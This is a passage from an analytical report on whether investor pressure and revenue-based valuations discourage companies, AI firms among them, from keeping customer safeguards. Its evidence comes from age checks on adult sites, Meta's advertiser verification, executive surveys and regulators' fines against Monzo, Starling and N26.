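The 51% overstates how many customers Pornhub lost. Google locates a search by its internet address, so a Texan using a VPN server in California counts as a Californian. In most states, people were also reacting to Pornhub closing its site rather than asking for identification. The site stayed open in Louisiana with a mild check, since the state's system could confirm that visitors were over 18 without revealing who they were. Lang and colleagues found a broadly similar drop there, so even a check that protects privacy seems to drive many people away.

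Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from about 550,000 American adults on a panel run by the research firm Comscore. Comscore knows where its panel members live, so the study could identify their home states even when they used VPNs. It compared browsing before and after each state's restrictions with browsing in other states over the same weeks.

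Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 leading adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to unrestricted sites, and 10 were no longer spent on adult sites. The sites that restricted access therefore lost 20 of their 50 hours, or 40%. Half of that loss was displaced and half deterred, a much more even split than in the example of A and B. The effects stayed stable for several weeks.

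Pornhub's own visitor counts by state would have shown a loss of nearly all visitors. A company that judges a safeguard by such counts could greatly overestimate how many customers the safeguard drives away.

The 40% figure comes from a panel that misses private browsing, where much pornography use probably takes place, and that consists mostly of desktop computers. A block leaves even customers who would accept an identity check with no legitimate way in, so a check might drive away fewer customers. The panel contains only adults, so none of the lost customers it recorded were the children the laws were meant to keep out.

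### Britain after July 2025

Britain offers better evidence of the effect of the check itself, because its biggest pornography sites stayed open and asked for proof of age when the rules took effect on 25 July 2025. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) from Ofcom, which enforces the rules, estimates that daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. The data run to January 2026, so the drop was more than a brief reaction.

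Some of the missing visitors were using VPNs. According to Ofcom figures cited by Jain in *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage*, the number of daily VPN users in Britain rose from about 650,000 before the age-verification rules to 1.5 million in mid-August, then settled at around 900,000 in November. About 70% of the surge had faded within about three months. Not everyone who started using a VPN was visiting pornography sites, and Ofcom's traffic estimate misses people who turned on a VPN before they began browsing.

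Pornhub claimed a 77% fall in British visitors. The BBC could not verify this, but reported in *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* that Google searches for the site had dropped by almost half. Even if Pornhub's figure is accurate, the fall across the sector would be smaller, because visitors who switched from Pornhub to other sites still count towards the sector's total.

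Ofcom compared traffic at 58 pornography sites to see whether age checks displaced visitors to sites without them. Visits fell sharply at sites that introduced checks and stayed broadly stable overall at those that never did. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000. The number of sites with checks among the 100 most popular began to fall in January 2026 because sites without checks were moving up the list. Displacement can therefore grow over time as customers discover the alternatives.

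The British figures are also relevant to the theory that a rule hurts each company less when its rivals must follow it too. All ten of the most popular sites in Britain had checks, whereas in America two of the three biggest ignored the laws. Total use fell by about a third in Britain and a tenth in America, which fits the idea that people are more likely to give up when the obvious substitutes also have checks. But the British figure is for visitors and the American one is for hours, and Ofcom had no comparison country, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

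Lost traffic doesn't always reduce revenue. One provider told Ofcom that falling engagement had reduced its ability to make a profit in Britain, but other evidence from providers suggested that revenue could hold steady when the remaining visitors used a site more. Sites that depend on advertising to large audiences are more exposed to lost traffic than those with paying subscribers. Among the companies that Ofcom examined, the checks had a median cost of about six pence, and none cost more than 30 pence.

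The choice of check also affects how many customers a company loses. One pornography provider dropped digital identity services after a week because the process was long and users were abandoning it. Checks also turn away some legitimate customers. At the pornography sites in Ofcom's sample, on average only 65% of people who completed a check were classified as adults. The rest included both children and adults who looked too young to clear the safety margin built into a face scan. Some of these adults may have passed a second check.

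Company accounts are harder to interpret than traffic data. Roblox, a games platform popular with children, reported that its bookings (a measure of customer purchases) fell 12% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026) lists new safety and moderation tools among the causes of lower engagement. But two hit games had inflated the 2025 figures, and Roblox had also changed its recommendations to favour games that keep players for longer over those that earn money quickly. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the fall the safety tools caused.

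### Whether the checks stopped the right people

Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14. After the rules took effect, 8% of them visited a pornography site in a given month. Half of these children reached only sites with age checks, and 87% of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests many children were turned away or moved on quickly.

Five children visited pornography sites both before and after the change. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, as the law intended, although five children are too few to support an estimate. But one 14-year-old who had used only Pornhub before the change visited 25 different sites after it. Almost half the sites that children visited had no check. The policy seems to have worked well at individual sites but less well across the market, because the most determined children looked for other sites.

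Ofcom found that visitors stay longer on a site when the age check comes later. Some sites show a blank page until a visitor proves their age, while others let people browse preview images first. A later check can help a site keep more potential customers, but it also increases the risk that children will see something they shouldn't.

A check can add friction without visibly protecting anyone. In May 2025, before the rules took effect, 12% of British internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, and the figure was still 12% in December. The four dating services Ofcom examined relied heavily on face scans, and two didn't test whether the scan showed a live person or a photograph. They have since begun to tighten their checks.

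### Identity checks on Meta's advertisers

Advertisers resemble the businesses that buy AI services more than pornography viewers do. Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%, according to a Reuters investigation based on internal documents (Carrier Management, 2025). On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that is a loss of up to $7.9 billion, about four times the cost of the checks.

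The estimate also implies that most advertisers would comply. Verified advertisers already accounted for about 55% of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024. If the company lost 4.8% of its revenue, all of it from unverified advertisers, it would still keep about 89% of the revenue from that group.

Much of the 4.8% would be revenue a company should want to lose, because many of the lost customers would be the ones the check was meant to catch. In 2022 Meta's staff found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones.

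Meta was able to test its forecast when Taiwan and Singapore made verification compulsory. Scam advertisements there fell immediately by as much as 29%, according to Meta's own tests. Taiwan's government credits its stricter regime with a 96% fall in investment scam advertisements, but that regime also included automated scanning and a public reporting system.

The revenue loss stayed small because Meta's systems showed the blocked advertisements more often to people in countries without the rule. This recovered much of the lost revenue but also shifted the harm to those countries. Staff concluded that only global enforcement would stop this. The results from these markets therefore can't show what worldwide verification would cost.

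Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other, more effective tools. He said user reports of scams had halved in the past year and 70% of revenue now came from verified advertisers. Meta planned to announce universal verification in 2025 but cancelled the announcement, for reasons not given in the documents. Google, a large competitor, apparently found the loss bearable, since it began a similar policy in 2020 and has verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

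### How far the results apply to AI companies

The estimated losses are 4.8% of revenue at Meta, roughly 29% of card spending in Italy, a third of adult-site visitors in Britain, and 40% of hours on the American sites that restricted access. Only Meta's figure is a share of a company's revenue, and it is an internal forecast of the most that Meta might lose. If a company lost 29% of its revenue, its revenue multiple would have to rise by 41% to keep its valuation the same.

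None of these studies measured sign-up steps, identity checks or rate limits at an AI company, so any estimate for AI has to be inferred from other businesses. The results for pornography sites probably overstate the loss an AI company would see among business customers. Visitors to those sites are unusually keen to stay anonymous, often pay nothing and can find a substitute within seconds. A company buying an AI service usually has to give its name and payment details anyway, and one check can cover years of purchases. It may also have built software around a particular model, which makes switching expensive.

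Individual developers and subscribers are more like the consumers in these studies. If a provider asks them for a passport, they can try a rival or download an open-weight model, which they can run without an account. Dishonest customers have the most reason to look for ways around the check, as some of the children in Britain did.

The effect on revenue depends as much on the mix of customers as on the share who leave. Suppose an AI company has 10,000 small customers paying $100 a month each and ten large ones paying $1 million a month each. If an identity check drives away 40% of the small customers, the company loses $400,000 a month, or 3.6% of its revenue. If one large customer leaves, perhaps over data retention rather than the identity check, the company loses 9%.

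## Studies of how managers respond to investor pressure

The risk of losing customers would discourage managers from adding an identity check only if they expect investors to mind the loss and if they care enough about the share price to act. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of pressure at listed companies, where investors watch profit and managers can raise it by cutting spending. Some asked managers what they would do, and others looked at spending and workplace injuries when managers had the most to gain from a good profit figure.

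### What executives say they would do

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed financial executives at 401 companies, mostly in November 2003, and separately interviewed 20 executives. They asked what a company might do, within the accounting rules, if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. Among executives at listed companies, 79.9% said it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55.3% said it would delay a new project even at a small cost in value. Only 7.9% said it would change its accounting assumptions. The survey's better-known finding, that 78% of executives would give up some value for smoother earnings, concerns smoothing rather than hitting a target.

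The technology companies, only about 40 in number, were more willing to act than the others. Ninety per cent would cut discretionary spending, and 62.5% would offer customers incentives to buy more that quarter, compared with 36.1% of other companies. The finding on incentives is closer to the AI case because it concerns sales rather than costs.

To find out how much a missed target matters, Graham and colleagues described a project with a 16% return at a company whose cost of capital is 12%, so it would create value. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share, and the project would lower this quarter's figure by 10 cents. The last three columns give the average probability that the company would go ahead with it.

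| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Listed companies | Listed technology companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 74% | 79% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 51% | 63% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 45% | 53% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 46% | 46% |

The project is equally good in every row, but listed companies are 21 percentage points less likely to accept it when it would make them miss the target. That is a substantial effect, though most companies remain more likely than not to accept. The last row is harder to explain. A company heading for $1.40 will miss badly whatever it does, so the target is no reason to refuse the project, yet executives were if anything less willing to go ahead. They may dislike any fall in reported earnings, or they may want to save cash in such a bad quarter.

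The 46 private companies in the survey were about as willing as listed companies to cut discretionary spending (86.4%), but only 39.1% of them said that meeting targets helped their share price, compared with 82.2% of listed companies. Almost 70% of the private companies said that meeting targets helped them avoid breaking the conditions of their loans, against 26.5% of listed companies. Managers can therefore sacrifice long-term value to meet a short-term target even when an investor's valuation is not the main reason. An AI company that holds regular funding rounds and tender offers has more cause to think about its share price than most private companies did in 2003.

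Managers seem to try to hit targets more for the sake of their careers than for their bonuses. One interviewed executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." More than three-quarters of executives at listed companies said that hitting targets helped the management team's reputation, while only 40.1% said it helped employees earn bonuses.

Finance chiefs also said in the interviews that the market is more forgiving when a company can show that it missed its target because of accounting adjustments than when it sold fewer units. This suggests that investors might be less forgiving of a miss caused by a safeguard, such as an identity check that turns customers away. The company could explain the reason, but it would still have to report lower sales.

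Only 10.4% of the executives approached took part, and their companies were larger and more profitable than the typical listed company. Graham and colleagues also acknowledge that beliefs may not match actions and that executives may repeat what they learned at business school. The main weakness as evidence about safeguards is that the question grouped research, advertising and maintenance. An executive willing to cancel an advertising campaign might refuse to postpone a safety inspection.

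### How venture capitalists value companies

Start-ups answer to a different kind of investor, the venture capitalist. For *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. When setting a valuation, 86% of firms considered the anticipated exit (the later sale or listing in which they hope to get their money back) important, and 80% considered comparable companies' valuations important. Only 22% used net present value, which adds up a company's expected future cash flows after discounting the later ones.

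An investor who values a company by its exit is trying to predict what the next buyer will pay. If that buyer is likely to use a revenue multiple, the investor has a reason to use one too, even if it is a poor measure of the company's worth. Venture capitalists seem prepared to pay prices they consider too high. In one survey, more than 90% of them said that unicorns (private companies valued at over $1 billion) were overvalued, and those who had invested in a unicorn were just as likely to say so. But the survey doesn't show whether they compared companies by revenue or by something else.

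Other answers suggest that venture capitalists put less pressure on managers than the stock market does. Venture capitalists reported that only 28% of their companies met financial projections, so a missed projection is unlikely to alarm them. When choosing an investment, 47% of firms considered the management team the most important factor, and 1% the valuation. About 60% of venture capitalists also interacted with a new portfolio company at least once a week in the first six months. An investor in such close contact could learn that an identity check had caused a fall in sales, and that knowledge would remove much of the pressure in Stein's model. An investor with a small stake in a very large funding round may get much less information.

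The sample probably contains too many successful investors, because Gompers and colleagues got many of their responses from alumni of leading business schools. Response rates ranged from 37% among Chicago graduates to 4% among people found through a commercial database. The survey also predates the AI boom.

Venture capitalists have some reason to restrain misconduct. *Disciplining Delegated Monitors* (Tian, Udell and Yu, 2016) examines venture firms that failed to prevent fraud at companies they took public. These firms' reputations suffered, which affected their later dealings with their own investors, other venture firms and the banks that manage listings. However, the fraud in that study hurt shareholders, who do business with venture capitalists and can punish them, while the victims of a scam run through a poorly screened AI account usually have no way to punish the company's investors.

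### What happens when executives' shares vest

Surveys can't show how far executives act on their answers. Graham and colleagues suspect that their figures are too low, because few people like to admit damaging their own company. But an executive who reports being willing to make cuts hasn't yet made any, and colleagues or directors might object to an attempt.

Company records rarely show why executives acted as they did. A chief executive who expects trouble may sell shares and also cut investment, in which case the sale didn't cause the cut. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) avoids much of this problem by using the dates on which chief executives' shares and options vested, when they became free to sell the shares or exercise the options. Boards had mostly fixed these dates several years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to reflect the company's prospects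 at the time of vesting.

When the amount of equity vesting in a quarter was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average quarter and a fairly high one), chief executives sold $140,000 more in shares, or 16% of the average. Yearly growth in investment in research and equipment fell by 0.2% of the company's total assets, or 11% of the average investment ratio. At a company with $10 billion of assets, that is about $20 million a year. In the same quarter, analysts also raised their earnings forecasts, and companies were more likely to announce good news about earnings. Chief executives' sales were concentrated just after these announcements.

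The cuts may not have been harmful if chief executives tend to invest too much, since caring about the current share price could make them more careful. Edmans and colleagues looked for other signs of greater efficiency, such as lower operating expenses relative to sales, and found none. Boards might also have scheduled vesting for quarters in which they expected few good investments, but the result held for grants made at least two years earlier, when that would have been difficult to predict.

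This still doesn't prove that the cuts destroyed value. Because it is hard to show that an action caused by incentives harms a company in the long run, *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) examines share buybacks and acquisitions, where later returns give some indication of whether the decision was good. Those returns were worse when more of the chief executive's equity had been vesting. This makes it more plausible that the investment cuts were harmful too, although buybacks and acquisitions are very different decisions from investment cuts.

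Investors may not be completely fooled. In an earlier draft of the vesting study, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that vesting made a company more likely to narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, but the market responded less favourably when it did. That fits Stein's argument that managers will inflate a figure even when buyers already distrust it.

Vesting dates and tender offers both let insiders turn a high share price into cash. But a company can choose when to hold a tender, and it will probably choose a time when business is going well. If the company loosens a safeguard shortly before a tender, managers may have done it to raise the price, or they may have scheduled the tender to follow a change they had already planned for other reasons. Vesting dates fixed years ahead largely rule out the second explanation.

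The vesting effect was also generally weaker at larger and younger companies, and at companies with more large outside shareholders, who have reason to look beyond current earnings. The leading AI companies are large and young, so the average effect may overstate the pressure on them.

### Workplace injuries

Cutting research mainly hurts the company's own future, while weakening a safeguard can hurt other people. The closest evidence on harm to others comes from workplace safety. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury records from individual American workplaces with their parent companies' earnings. Injury and illness rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably.

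Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at companies that just met or narrowly beat their forecasts, as we would expect if pressure to reach a target makes managers take risks with safety. Companies that beat their forecasts comfortably didn't need to take such risks, and those that missed either didn't take them or didn't gain enough by doing so. The companies with more injuries also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending. The relationship was weaker where unions had a stronger presence and where injury claims had more effect on the employer's insurance premiums, which suggests that managers take fewer risks when someone is watching or when the company will pay for the harm.

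The study can't prove that the target caused the injuries. Companies don't end up just above a forecast at random, and a late rush of orders could both lengthen hours and raise profit enough to reach the target. Vesting dates provide a cleaner test, but the studies that use them don't measure safety directly.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found contrary evidence, at least for some investors. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, they followed American workplaces after private-equity funds bought their listed parent companies. Injury rates fell by more than a tenth, and the improvement lasted, even though such funds borrow heavily to buy companies and usually aim to sell them within several years, which might encourage them to save money on safety.

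This seriously challenges any theory that investors who plan to sell always weaken protection. A buyout fund cares a great deal about its sale price, which often depends on a multiple of earnings. But the fund controls the company and can inspect its operations, so it doesn't have to guess why costs rose. Safer workplaces may also save money through lower insurance premiums and fewer interruptions.

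The two injury studies are compatible if the stock market's attention to quarterly results causes the harm, because a buyout frees managers from analysts' forecasts. Cohn and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, but injuries might also fall after buyouts because funds choose which companies to buy, improve management generally, or replace dangerous work with machines. Neither study deals with harm to strangers, which may cost a company nothing, whereas an employer pays at least part of the cost of a worker's injury.

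### Headline valuations and the price investors paid

A reported multiple can also exaggerate what investors think a private company is worth. The press usually calculates a valuation by multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares. This treats every share as equally valuable, although the newest investors often receive preferred shares with rights that employees' ordinary shares lack. One common right, a liquidation preference, lets holders take their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

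Suppose a company with 90 million ordinary shares sells 10 million preferred shares at $100 each, giving it a headline valuation of $10 billion. A buyer will later pay either $15 billion or $500 million for the company, with equal probability. If the price is $15 billion, every share receives $150. If it is $500 million, the preferred shareholders take all of it, or $50 a share, and the ordinary shareholders get nothing.

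If we ignore the time until the sale, a preferred share is worth $100 on average, so the new investors paid a fair price. An ordinary share is worth only $75. The whole company is worth $7.75 billion, so the headline figure is 29% too high. If its annualised revenue is $400 million, the true multiple is 19.4 rather than the reported 25.

*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) made a more elaborate version of this calculation for 135 American unicorns, using the terms in their legal filings. Headline valuations were on average 48% above estimated fair value, and nearly half the companies fell below $1 billion after the correction. The estimates depend on a model of how each company's value might change, because private shares have no continuous market price to check them against. The overvaluation also varies with the terms of each deal, so the 48%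 average shouldn't be applied to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Investment terms can also hide the cost of a safeguard. A company that loses revenue after introducing an identity check can still announce a higher valuation than last time by offering new investors stronger protection in exchange for a higher price per share. Its headline multiple would then rise, even though investors thought the company was worth less. Gompers and colleagues found that venture capitalists were less willing to negotiate over liquidation preferences than over valuation, which suggests that they take these terms at least as seriously as the price.

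A stable multiple after a private funding round is weak evidence that investors don't mind a safeguard, unless the round's terms are known. This problem mostly disappears when a company lists, because preferred shares usually convert into ordinary ones, so the public price applies to shares with the same claim on the company's money. Anthropic's multiples since November 2026 are more reliable in this respect than its multiple in May.

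### What carries over to AI companies

The main limitation of these studies is the difference between earnings and revenue. A listed company that cuts maintenance raises its profit immediately. An AI company valued on revenue doesn't raise its valuation by dismissing the people who investigate misuse, because their salaries don't reduce sales. If revenue multiples matter, they should discourage safeguards that turn customers away but have little effect on those that only cost money. The studies of spending cuts and injuries can't test this, because they concern companies under pressure to show a profit.

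The more general finding, that managers change real decisions to improve a figure investors watch, especially when they will soon sell shares, does carry over to AI companies. The survey and the vesting study support it with different methods. The effects are moderate, and neither study can be used to estimate the probability that an AI company will drop an identity check.

Founders who control the votes have less reason to fear losing their jobs over one bad quarter. But the private companies in the 2003 survey were about as ready as listed ones to cut spending, so staying private does not guarantee that managers will be patient.

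Anthropic's listing makes the evidence from public companies more relevant to it. The company now has a daily share price, and analysts will compare its results with their forecasts every quarter. If the buyout study is right about the effects of stock-market pressure, going public could expose Anthropic to some of those effects. Listing should also make them easier to test for. Edmans and colleagues used disclosures required by American rules to estimate when chief executives' shares would vest, and researchers could eventually compare such dates with changes in Anthropic's safeguards.

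## Enforcement records of fast-growing fintech companies

App-only banks grew by making accounts quick to open, but the law required them to check who their customers were. Their managers had to choose between easy sign-up and careful screening years before AI companies did. Regulators' penalty notices give dates and quote internal reports, so they sometimes show how managers made a particular choice, which averages across hundreds of companies can't show.

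The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, fined Starling Bank £29 million in 2024 and Monzo £21 million in 2025. The German regulator, BaFin, fined N26 much less but limited how many customers it could accept each month.

### Monzo's lighter checks

Monzo obtained full banking permissions in April 2017. Over the four years from February 2018, it grew from 590,000 customers to 5.8 million, and its revenue rose from £2.7 million to £154 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), the regulator warned Monzo in December 2017 that it knew too little about what customers planned to do with their accounts. Monzo replied that it was taking appropriate action, but it still wasn't asking customers about this in August 2020. By then its staff had raised the problem several times, and one internal report in 2019 had called it a "regulatory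 breach".

The FCA found that Monzo asked few questions at sign-up partly so that customers could join with minimal "friction". Monzo also assumed that people would use its accounts in ordinary ways, and an early internal review had concluded that customers' transactions indicated crime better than sign-up checks did. Light screening would have been reasonable on that basis if the monitoring worked, but Monzo couldn't easily recognise an unusual payment without knowing what was usual for the customer, and its staff left 45% of alerts "undecided" in the first half of 2019.

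In early 2019 Monzo stopped requiring new customers to pass an address check. It had found that about 20% of existing current-account customers had failed the check, compared with 47% of those it considered higher risk. Failing was therefore some evidence of higher risk, but a poor reason to reject someone. If 2% of applicants were higher risk, a bank that refused everyone who failed would turn away about 20 ordinary customers for each risky one. Monzo could have asked people who failed for more evidence.

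Monzo advertised that it did not check addresses, and it let customers start making payments before their card arrived in the post. Some gave their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own office. The FCA accepted that dropping the check did not contradict official guidance at the time. But Monzo's policy was to serve only people living in Britain, and without the check it could no longer tell whether its customers lived there.

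Monzo was also slow to start checking applicants against a fraud database, which is harder to defend. In August 2018 it compared 69,685 of its customers with a database run by Cifas, a fraud-prevention service, and 8.72% matched, a high rate by Cifas's standards. Monzo's board didn't approve joining Cifas until March 2020, and the checks began that July, after the FCA had raised concerns. A database search takes an honest applicant no extra time, and Monzo later acknowledged that the searches would have prevented fraud losses and saved the expense of removing customers. They would also have meant fewer customers to report. The FCA gives no reason for the delay, so neglect is as plausible an explanation as reluctance to lose customers.

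### The bans on high-risk customers

In August 2020 Monzo agreed not to open accounts for high-risk customers until it had improved its controls. Starling agreed to a similar restriction in September 2021. The FCA calls this a voluntary requirement because the bank applies for it, at the regulator's request, but it is legally binding once in force. Both banks could still accept other customers. The FCA defined high risk with a list of 19 activities and characteristics for Monzo and 20 for Starling.

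Both banks broke the ban thousands of times. By June 2022 Monzo had opened 26,325 accounts for high-risk customers. It estimated that it might also have let in 34,262 such customers by failing to apply some checks or applying them to the wrong information, although the two groups may overlap. Starling opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 high-risk customers, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

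Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, and its annual revenue reached £452.8 million. An internal audit in November 2018 found significant gaps in its defences against financial crime, and the FCA was concerned that Starling hadn't adequately reported these findings to its board or to the regulator.

Incompetence seems to explain the breaches of the ban better than calculation does. A consultancy hired by Starling found that senior managers lacked experience with money-laundering rules and disagreed about who was responsible for the ban. Nobody had told the engineers who had to change the bank's systems about the ban. A law firm's review of Monzo found similar confusion. The FCA classed both banks' failings as negligent or inadvertent.

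One of the consultancy's findings suggests that growth played a part. Starling's managers sometimes received information about how to reduce or remove the ban, rather than whether the bank was obeying it. Starling began testing its compliance daily only in January 2023, and breaches fell sharply once it had fully automated those tests in May. It reported its first month without a breach in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the ban began.

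In July 2022 Starling discovered that 294 people whose accounts it had closed over suspected financial crime had opened new ones. It had previously reported 161 of these people to the authorities as suspicious. An AI company's ban on a user would likewise achieve little if nobody tested the software that enforces it.

Starling's worst technical failure came from a settings error and had almost nothing to do with friction. British banks must not deal with people under financial sanctions, so they compare customers' names with an official list. From July 2017, the error caused Starling's system to compare individual customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people on that list. Staff noticed in January 2023, after the system had produced no alerts for seven months, and they corrected and tested the settings within two weeks.

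A wish to keep sign-up quick can't explain why Starling's sanctions-screening error lasted more than five years, because honest customers wouldn't have noticed a working check. Growth may still have contributed indirectly, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict, because Starling had no formal way of testing its screening. But an inexperienced bank with patient owners could have made the same mistake.

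Neither of the FCA's notices mentions a funding round or a valuation. The notices are good evidence that growth coincided with weak checks and that Monzo deliberately preferred quick sign-up. They don't show that investors influenced that preference, because a bank with no outside investors would also want customers.

### N26's cap on new customers

On 5 October 2021, BaFin instead ordered N26, an app-only bank in Berlin, to accept no more than 50,000 new customers a month. N26 had been adding 170,000 a month, according to The Irish Times (2023), so the cap cut its intake by about 70%. In its announcement, *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021), BaFin blamed the bank's weak risk management on its "substantial growth" and said slower growth would let N26 put more resources into identifying customers, monitoring transactions and reporting suspicious ones.

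Before the order, BaFin had told N26 in May 2021 to correct deficiencies in its customer checks and computer monitoring, and in June it had fined the bank €4.25 million for reporting suspicious transactions late.

The British bans removed only high-risk customers, who brought in little revenue. N26's cap also kept out honest customers, and the bank could accept them again only by satisfying BaFin, which had said it might relax the limits as N26 made progress. A manager who cares only about next year's valuation would normally want to postpone spending on controls, but under a cap that spending is the quickest way to restore growth.

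N26 raised more than $900 million while the order was taking effect. Niggehoff (2021) reported the round in *N26 makes $900 million funding now official* on 18 October, 13 days after BaFin issued the order. N26 (2021) announced a valuation of more than $9 billion and disclosed that it would temporarily accept only 50,000 to 70,000 customers a month. The investors therefore almost certainly knew about the cap when they agreed on the price.

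The German magazine *Spiegel* reported that the conflict with BaFin had unsettled N26's investors. According to FF News' *N26 collects 700 million euros in funding*, which summarised the report, the founders had wanted a valuation of up to €9.3 billion and got about €8 billion. Two former managers told *Spiegel* that N26's leaders understood the danger to the company's reputation, but when they allocated money and staff, "the focus was mostly on expansion."

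This is the most direct evidence in the three cases on how investors treated weak controls, and it partly contradicts the hypothesis. If *Spiegel* was right, investors paid less because the bank had checked its customers too little. But even at €8 billion, N26's valuation was 2.6 times the previous €3.1 billion. A founder could reasonably conclude from this that investors had rewarded expansion far more than they had punished poor controls. The founders had also only hoped for €9.3 billion, and they might have fallen short of it even without any trouble from BaFin.

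PYMNTS's *N26 Faces Leadership Overhaul Amid Regulator Pressure* also reports that N26 had guaranteed the 2021 investors a return of 25% a year, which the headline valuation did not show. Over four years, that guarantee would turn $900 million into about $2.2 billion. Investors with that protection could accept a high price per share even if they expected the cap to last.

### Whether the cap lowered N26's valuation

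In April 2023, the venture arm of the insurer Allianz offered to sell its stake of about 5% in N26 at a price that valued the company at $3 billion, two-thirds below the 2021 figure. The cap was still in force. Italy's central bank had also barred N26 from accepting new customers there in March 2022, Retail Banker International reported.

Other payment companies lost a slightly larger share of their value, though. The Irish Times compared N26 with Klarna, whose valuation dropped by more than 80%, and Checkout.com, which cut its internal valuation from $40 billion to about $11 billion. Interest rates were rising, and investors had become less willing to pay for distant profits. The general fall in fintech valuations could therefore account for all of N26's decline. The $3 billion was also an asking price, which no buyer had yet accepted.

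The sales pitch is more informative than the price. The adviser selling the stake told potential buyers that growth would "pick up strongly" once BaFin removed the cap, which the adviser expected within months. The adviser evidently thought buyers would pay for new customers and see the cap as a temporary obstacle.

BaFin took longer than the adviser had predicted. It raised the cap to 60,000 in December 2023, according to the news site Sifted. N26 (2024) later announced that the cap would end on 1 June 2024. The bank had spent more than €100 million on compliance in two years. Its chief executive, Valentin Stalf, said the regulator's action had surely cost N26 billions of euros, because investors valued the bank less when it couldn't grow (Banking Dive, 2024).

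That estimate is possible but generous. If N26 had kept adding 170,000 customers a month, it would have gained about 3.8 million more by June 2024. A later BeBeez article put N26's annual revenue at about €440 million and its "revenue relevant" customers at 5 million, or about €88 each. If half of the 3.8 million had become such customers, they would have brought in about €167 million a year, and the loss would have reached €2 billion only if investors paid 12 times revenue. Demand might have slowed anyway, and Stalf had an obvious reason to blame the regulator for a lower valuation.

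N26's revenue still grew 27% in 2023 under the cap, and its losses halved to €100 million, because a bank can earn more from the customers it already has. Diverting staff to compliance may have hurt N26 as much as the cap on new customers did. Christian Nagel, an early investor, told Sifted that N26 had fallen further behind its competitors partly because its developers worked only on compliance for two years. An AI company whose engineers must build an identity check would also have to postpone other products, even if no customer objected to the check.

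The cap made N26 spend money on controls, but it didn't make the bank reliably well run. BaFin fined it another €9.2 million in May 2024 because in 2022, while the cap was in force, it had submitted suspicious-activity reports after they were due. In December 2025 BaFin announced that a 2024 audit had found "serious deficiencies", particularly in how N26 managed risks and complaints and organised its lending. BaFin barred the bank from new mortgage lending in the Netherlands and appointed another monitor, AML Intelligence reported. By then N26 had spent hundreds of millions of euros on its controls, according to Bloomberg's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025).

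In 2025 some of N26's investors reportedly wanted Stalf and his co-founder removed because of the bank's regulatory problems, and Stalf stepped down as chief executive, according to Sifted. Investors can therefore push for stronger controls as well as faster growth. But N26's investors seem to have done so only after a regulator had made weak controls expensive. They had put $900 million into the bank four years earlier, when BaFin had already made its failings public.

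### Fines compared with the value of growth

A company pays a fine once, while extra annual revenue raises its valuation by a multiple of that revenue. If investors value the company at 20 times revenue, a £20 million fine cancels the gain from only £1 million in extra annual revenue. The table applies this calculation to each bank, using 2023 revenue for the British banks and 2024 revenue for N26. The last column gives the revenue increase that would raise the valuation by as much as the fine.

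| Bank | Fines | Annual revenue | Fines as a share of revenue | Revenue increase that offsets the fines at a multiple of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling | £29.0 million | £452.8 million | 6.4% | 0.32% |
| Monzo | £21.1 million | £355.6 million | 5.9% | 0.30% |
| N26 | €13.5 million | €440 million | 3.1% | 0.15% |

If quick sign-up raised Starling's revenue by just a third of 1%, the gain in valuation at 20 times revenue would have covered the fine. That multiple comes from AI companies, and investors may well pay less for a bank. At 5 times revenue, the British banks would have needed about 1.2% to 1.3% more revenue to cover their fines, which is still a small amount for companies growing this quickly.

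Breaking the bans, by contrast, brought in little money. The FCA calculated that Starling earned only £900,000 from the prohibited customers. Even if Starling had earned all of that in one year, a revenue multiple of 20 would have added £18 million to its valuation, much less than the fine. The FCA identified no direct financial benefit to Monzo. Light checks were commercially valuable because they let millions of ordinary customers join quickly, and the FCA did not try to estimate that value.

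The FCA considered the incentive to grow when it set Monzo's fine. Its usual formula produced a penalty of only £805,250 for breaking the ban, because the formula starts from revenue and the affected accounts had earned little. The FCA added £10 million, partly because a small penalty might lead firms to decide that the financial advantages of growth outweighed the risk. It didn't find that Monzo had reasoned this way. Starling's penalty under the formula was about £168 million, which the FCA considered disproportionate and cut to £40 million. Both banks then received a 30% discount for settling.

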